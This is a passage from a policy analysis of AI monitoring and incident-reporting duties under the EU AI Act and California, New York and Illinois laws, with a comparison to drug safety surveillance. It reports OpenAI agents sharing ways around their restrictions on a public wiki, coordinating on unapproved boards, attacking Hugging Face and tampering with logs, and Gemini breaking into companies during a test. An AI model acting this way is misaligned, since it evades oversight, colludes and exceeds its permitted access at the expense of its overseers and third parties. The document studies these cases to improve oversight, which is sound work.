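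OpenAI intends to watch its agents' written reasoning more closely, and the Code lists this as one way to monitor models without public weights. If new models no longer write down their reasoning in a form that people or other models can check, a company could run every monitor it promised and still see much less. The AI Office would therefore need evidence of how often the monitors detect misbehaviour, as well as a description of them.

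### Where the cases stand in December

As of early December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expect the Commission to open formal investigations in December or January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). They also said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

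If the Commission took that approach, it would have to address the research exemption, but it wouldn't have to prove that either company had missed a reporting deadline. The harm would matter mainly as evidence that the risk assessment was poor, so the Commission might not need to show that the break-ins fall under one of the four categories in Article 3(49). If it fined either company, the case would probably go to the EU's Court of Justice, which could then settle how far the exemption extends.

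### Relying on companies to report themselves

OpenAI reported the attack on Hugging Face, which was the hardest incident to hide. Hugging Face is a large company with its own security staff, and OpenAI could not safely assume that it would miss hundreds of agents attacking it. The incidents on the wiki and the software registry were smaller, and the public learned of them from outsiders. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may interpret the duty to report rather narrowly. OpenAI may also have been right that those two incidents fell below the legal threshold, but nobody outside the company could check, because it had the logs and made the judgement itself.

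Delays elsewhere suggest that this was more than a misunderstanding of European law. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but waited a month before emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Google took nearly two months to disclose that Gemini had hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports Google's explanation that the model had guessed credentials for systems it believed were part of the test.

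A company that finds an incident before anyone else has a financial reason to stay silent. Suppose that reporting would cost it an amount *R* in lawsuits, delays and lost customers, and that silence would cost it *F* in fines and lost trust if someone else exposed the incident. If the chance of exposure is *p*, silence is cheaper whenever

*pF < R*

If reporting an incident would cost a company €30 million and the penalty for not reporting it is €200 million, the company can expect to save money by staying silent when the chance of exposure is below 15%. These figures are invented, and many companies would report for better reasons than money. But the example shows that a large fine does little to encourage reporting of incidents that outsiders are unlikely to discover. All the incidents described here left traces on somebody else's computers. An agent that deceived its supervisors or copied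 files within the company's own network would leave no such traces, and nobody knows how many of these incidents there have been.

OpenAI and Anthropic deserve some credit. Both published detailed accounts, including findings that embarrassed them, and OpenAI opened its records to METR and Redwood Research. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed further cases of misaligned behaviour and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. If the AI Office punished companies mainly for what they had disclosed, they would have reason to disclose less. The Office could avoid this by treating promptly reported incidents leniently and concealed ones severely.

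The AI Office has also opened channels that don't depend on the provider. Mätzler lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers. An employee who has seen the logs could tell the AI Office about an incident that left no trace outside the company. In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil-society groups ask the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers say about themselves, such as the evaluation results they report. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined the letter.

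Earlier reporting might have helped. In May, OpenAI's agents used a public wiki to exchange ways around their restrictions. In July, about 1,200 of them used another unapproved message board while hundreds attacked Hugging Face. If OpenAI had discovered the wiki messages promptly and reported them as a near miss, the AI Office could have asked before July how the company stopped its agents from coordinating. However, the Code did not clearly require that report, and the AI Office could not yet have compelled an answer.

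## How else a monitoring duty could be designed

The EU's monitoring duty is broad but lets each company choose most of its methods. California, New York and Illinois have passed narrower laws with more specific requirements, and drug regulators have decades of experience tracking drugs after they go on sale.

### The laws of California, New York and Illinois

Fischer and Presta point out that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its AI agents have broken out of a test, so the US duties come from state laws. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315.

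AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* set out the three laws, which share most of their wording. They apply to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

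A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. When the developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another schedule it has set or agreed, it must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models.

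| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration and incident reports in 2027, frameworks and audits in 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours, on the same basis |
| Deadline if someone may die or be seriously hurt | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
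| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Registration and fees | None | Registration every two years, and a share of the state's costs | Registration every year, and a share of the state's costs |
| First public summary of incidents | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

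New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter than every deadline in the EU's Code except the two-day one for critical infrastructure. But developers will rarely have to meet it, because few events count as a "critical safety incident". The theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, and a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury or causes a catastrophe on the scale just described. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This category comes closest to covering the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs, but a prosecutor would still have to prove the increase in risk. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition.

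An earlier version of the RAISE Act had two provisions that the final text lacks. It covered the escape or theft of weights, critical failures of technical controls and unauthorised use of a model, according to the National Law Review. It also required a yearly independent audit, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*.

None of the three laws requires a developer to monitor how people use its model. The closest requirement is that a large developer describe in its framework how it identifies critical safety incidents. If the developer promises there to study its logs, the promise becomes enforceable, but it doesn't have to make one. It also doesn't have to give the state a new assessment when other people write better agent software for a model it released a year ago. New York could change this without a new law, because its oversight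 office may consider additional reporting requirements that serve safety and transparency.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A firm with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The EU could fine the same firm up to $1.5 billion. The main civil penalties apply only to large developers. Smaller developers must also report incidents, but these provisions set no fine if they don't.

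The state laws disregard dangerous information that a model provides if people can get it in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose model. On this point, the laws improve on most discussions of marginal risk. A developer can't excuse its model's advice on pathogens by pointing to a rival's open-weight model, and a series of releases can't gradually raise the baseline of information that counts as already available.

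Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a first step that uses structured transparency to gather evidence for later regulation. That plan is reasonable if the reports contain evidence. Developers and the public can both report incidents through California's confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*), but it may contain very little because the definition is so narrow.

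### How medicine watches its products

Drug companies usually test a new medicine on a few thousand people. If it harms one patient in 50,000, they will probably find out only after it goes on sale, so regulators require them to keep looking for harms.

Doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects of drugs to a central database, without having to prove that the drug caused them. The company also writes periodic safety reports estimating how many people have taken the drug and reconsidering whether its benefits outweigh its risks. In the EU, these are normally due every six months for the first two years on the market, every year for the next two, and every three years after that. Makers of riskier medical devices must send similar reports at least once a year and follow up on patients who use the devices.

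Voluntary reports are bad at revealing an increase in a common illness, so regulators can also order further studies. After the painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999, doctors had little reason to blame it for a patient's heart attack, because heart attacks are common among older people. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial found more heart attacks and strokes among those taking it. AI-assisted fraud poses the same difficulty, because fraud was common before chatbots and a victim's report rarely shows whether the fraud would have succeeded without a model.

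When a product proves too dangerous, the company recalls it. Batch numbers on medicines and identification codes on devices help hospitals find the affected items.

### A reporting ratio of four

Regulators search their databases for harms that people report unusually often about one product. The same calculation would work for AI models. Suppose a regulator has 1,000 reports about one model, of which 20 concern dangerous medical advice. It has 10,000 reports about all other models, of which 50 concern such advice. The proportional reporting ratio is

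*(20 / 1,000) / (50 / 10,000) = 2% / 0.5% = 4*

Dangerous medical advice accounts for four times as large a share of reports about this model as of reports about the others. Evans, Waller and Davis proposed a widely used rule for drugs in *Use of Proportional Reporting Ratios (PRRs) for Signal Generation from Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reports* (2001). Under this rule, a regulator should take a closer look when there are at least three reports of a problem, the ratio is at least 2, and a chi-squared test, which checks whether chance could explain the difference, gives at least 4. In this example the test gives about 32, well above the threshold, so the regulator should look more closely at the model.

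The ratio compares reports with other reports and leaves out how many people used each model, so it doesn't show that the model is four times as dangerous. If the model has 10 million users and the others have 20 million between them, it has 2 reports of dangerous medical advice per million users and the others have 2.5. Its ratio is high only because its users complain less about everything else. The ratio can also fall when the advice is just as bad as before. If a price rise led to 4,000 more complaints about the model, the medical reports would drop to 0.4% of its total and the ratio to 0.8.

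An investigator would therefore read the 20 reports, check that they don't all describe the same case, and find out which version of the model each person used. The investigator would then ask the model the same questions and get usage figures from its provider.

### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

A drug has approved uses, and a regulator can ask whether it is safe for them. Ziosi and colleagues note that safety standards generally begin by defining a product's intended use, and that most risk-management standards for AI date from when systems were narrower. A general-purpose model has no defined set of uses, so a safety report on "the use of the model" would have to cover tasks as different as preparing tax returns, writing love letters and creating malware.

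Misuse also differs from a side effect because the people responsible try to avoid detection. Criminals change their wording when a filter blocks them and don't report that a model has helped them. Their victims may never learn that a model was involved. A fall in reports could therefore mean that the model has become safer or that the people misusing it have become more careful.

The biggest difference between open-weight models and medicines is that developers can't recall weights once people have downloaded them. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of the US Congress introduced a bill that would make developers keep the technical ability to slow or shut down any model that cost $100 million or more to train, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul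 announces* that New York's governor has raised a similar idea, a "kill switch". No publisher of open weights could guarantee that such a switch would work, because users could remove it from their own copies. Read literally, the bill could therefore prohibit publishing the weights of the most expensive models, and Congress ought to debate such a ban openly if it wants one.

Medicine's most useful lesson for AI is to combine methods, since reports, regular reviews and ordered studies find different problems.

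### Usage figures and compulsory retests

A reporting ratio is much more useful if the regulator also knows how many people use each model. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop proposed that governments collect usage figures by industry and region. Providers could add figures on bans and blocked requests. The law would have to define each term, because otherwise one company might count every blocked message while another counted each blocked conversation once.

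Providers already count requests to bill their customers, so they could compile the basic figures with little extra work. A regulator could keep each company's figures confidential and publish only combined totals, so that competitors learn little. For an open-weight model, the figures would cover only the copies that companies host, and the regulator should state that in every table it publishes.

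The law could also specify dates and events that require a new risk assessment. The EU's Code lets each signatory choose its own trigger points. A regulator could instead require every provider to retest its most capable models once a year, and sooner if a model's users increase tenfold or new agent software greatly improves the model's results on an agreed test. Davidson and colleagues' proposal for a safety buffer supports setting these triggers well below the level considered dangerous.

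Banerjee and Raju describe a more ambitious version in which software continually estimates a system's expected harm and adjusts the system to keep the estimate within a "risk budget". They acknowledge that someone must first quantify the harm and the acceptable limit. Nobody can do that convincingly for a biological attack, so a simple event such as a tenfold rise in users makes a better legal trigger.

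Retesting also works for open-weight models and can be cheap. The UK's AI Security Institute spent about $10 per attempt on long hacking tasks, so five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost around $3,500 in computing. Staff time would cost more, and testing how well a model helps with laboratory work would cost far more.

### Duties for hosts and download sites

The RAISE Act does not cover companies that only host, license or build on other developers' models, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. California and Illinois define frontier developers in almost the same way. Leaving these companies out matters most for open-weight models, because a cloud company may be the only one that can see how people use them.

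Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that cloud companies verify the identity of customers who buy very large amounts of computing power, much as banks do for account holders. The US security agencies that complained about distillation want clouds and routing services to share information about suspicious accounts. A monitoring law could require large hosts to record which models they run, count the requests, and report serious misuse they discover. It could also require download sites to pass a developer's warnings on to everyone who offers a derivative of that developer's model.

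Identity checks and record-keeping would be expensive for a small host, so the duty should apply only above a certain volume of traffic or only to the most capable models. Some users would move to hosts in other countries or to their own computers, but the duty would still reach many of the companies that serve the largest open models. It is probably the most useful addition to the current rules on open weights. Europe could start by asking hosts for request counts, which contain no private text.

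### Researchers and auditors

The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms to study systemic risks. A similar rule for AI providers would let outsiders check a provider's account of how its model is used. Conversations with a chatbot are often more private than posts on a social network, so researchers should normally work with summaries like those Clio produces, or inside a secure system that they can't copy text from. The provider would have to pay for that system, and the regulator would have to vet applicants. To study how people use open-weight models, researchers would need data from hosts or volunteers.

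Illinois has gone furthest on audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the premises without taking notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

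Under the law's text, these audits check whether the developer has complied with the section on frameworks and disclosures, so a developer with a weak framework could pass by following it faithfully. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the audits more broadly, as examining a model's risks and mitigations. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, which gives an auditor that hopes to be rehired the next year a reason to be lenient.

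Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia have also voluntarily committed to four layers of controls and audits by signing a White House accord. A law could make such audits more informative by requiring the auditor to test whether monitoring works. The auditor could slip 200 realistic but harmless imitations of dangerous conversations into the provider's traffic. If the monitors caught 150, the estimated detection rate would be 75%, give or take about six percentage points. This wouldn't measure performance against an inventive attacker, but it would be more useful than certifying that a monitoring policy exists.

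An audit like this would cost more than a document review, and few people have the expertise to do it. It would also work only for hosted copies. For an open-weight model, the auditor could instead check whether the developer had retested the model, searched for dangerous derivatives and answered reports of flaws.

### Wider access as a reward for good results

The Code lists staged access as an optional safeguard. A stricter law could require a developer to show satisfactory results from one group of users before opening its most capable models to a larger group. Tse and colleagues recommend a voluntary version.

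The law would need to set conditions that a developer could fail to meet. It might require the developer to monitor a minimum number of sessions, patch every serious jailbreak found so far, and then undergo a new outside test. A fixed waiting period would be easier to enforce, but a developer could satisfy it by doing nothing.

The rule's main drawback is that honest users have to wait for a better model, and a competitor under looser rules may attract them in the meantime. The benefit is also small if people can already download something equally capable. The rule therefore shouldn't apply to every release, but it suits a model that would give a dangerous capability to many people who don't already have it.

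For open weights, such a rule would matter most at the last step, from hosting to publication, because the developer can't reverse it.

### Surveillance, small developers and false reassurance

Civil libertarians have good reason to fear a legal duty to monitor. If the law punishes a company for missing dangerous conversations, the company will store more text, read more of it and report more innocent people. Very few conversations are dangerous, so even an accurate system would mostly flag harmless ones.

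A law can reduce this danger by requiring companies to measure and disclose how well their monitoring works, without requiring them to catch every offender. It can also limit how long companies keep text and require the police to get a court order before reading it. These limits don't remove the objection, because companies would still have to store some text. No version of the duty should cover what people do with a model on their own computers.

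Small developers have a different complaint, which is that compliance is harder for them to fund. A large company can hire a compliance department, but a university group that publishes a model may earn no revenue from it. The American laws address this with a $500 million revenue threshold, and New York also exempts academic research at its accredited colleges. But a developer's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are, and California's legislature acknowledges in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and need further legislation.

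A better design would base the duties on a model's capabilities and reduce the cost of meeting them. A public institute could retest a small developer's open-weight model and publish the results. The developer would still have to assess the model before release and answer reports of flaws. If a developer can't afford to assess a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, it shouldn't publish the weights.

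Monitoring can also make people feel safer than they are. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls SB 53 foundational but limited, and asks whether rules centred on disclosure deal adequately with catastrophic risk. A hospital might cut back its own checks after reading that a provider has passed its audit, even though the auditor looked only at paperwork.

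Publishing detection rates would help, as would requiring providers to state how much they can't see, such as the share of traffic under zero-retention contracts. But reports can't make up for a regulator that never acts on them. This objection is the most serious of the three, because a weak duty could use up the political will for a better one.

### What 36 people can supervise

The AI Office unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 employees when enforcement began in August 2026, according to The Next Web. In May, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned that the Office's resources didn't match its tasks. The Office and its outside evaluators had also struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

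Thirty-six people working 200 days a year each provide 7,200 working days. If the unit receives 30 reports on new models and spends 60 days on each, that takes 1,800 days. Ten evaluations of its own, at 200 days each, take another 2,000. That leaves 3,400 days for incidents, information requests and legal disputes, which is tight but possible. With 200 reports, the reading alone would take 12,000 days. These workloads are guesses, but they show that the staff time needed depends heavily on the number of models. The Code's drafters warned that hundreds might eventually cross the compute threshold.

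The unit has some help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But the panel is advisory and can't replace full-time investigators. National authorities, which supervise most AI products, are also behind. Only eight member states had told the Commission about their central contact points by March 2026, according to a parliamentary briefing cited in 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

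Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to increase the number of posts from 36 to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). If each post cost €150,000 a year, including overheads, 160 would cost €24 million a year. Ten large providers could cover that by paying €2.4 million each. From 2027, New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of supervision, but the AI Act has no such fee. The Digital Services Act does, with a cap based on a platform's net income. That cap would work badly for AI, because a developer that spends heavily and makes a loss would pay nothing.

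American regulators are starting with even fewer resources. In September 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul announced the first full-time hire at New York's oversight office, Spangler reported. In November, the state's attorney general set up a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). States could save some effort by sharing reports. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests using a secure platform that financial regulators already have. Sharing across borders is harder, though the EU has backed a proposal led by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026).

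With its present staff, the AI Office could collect standard usage figures, set compulsory retest dates and require early reports before the most capable open-weight releases. It could also have auditors measure detection rates at the providers' expense, and then check a sample of the auditors' work. It doesn't have the staff to vet hundreds of researchers, supervise every cloud host or approve each expansion of access, so those duties should wait until it does.
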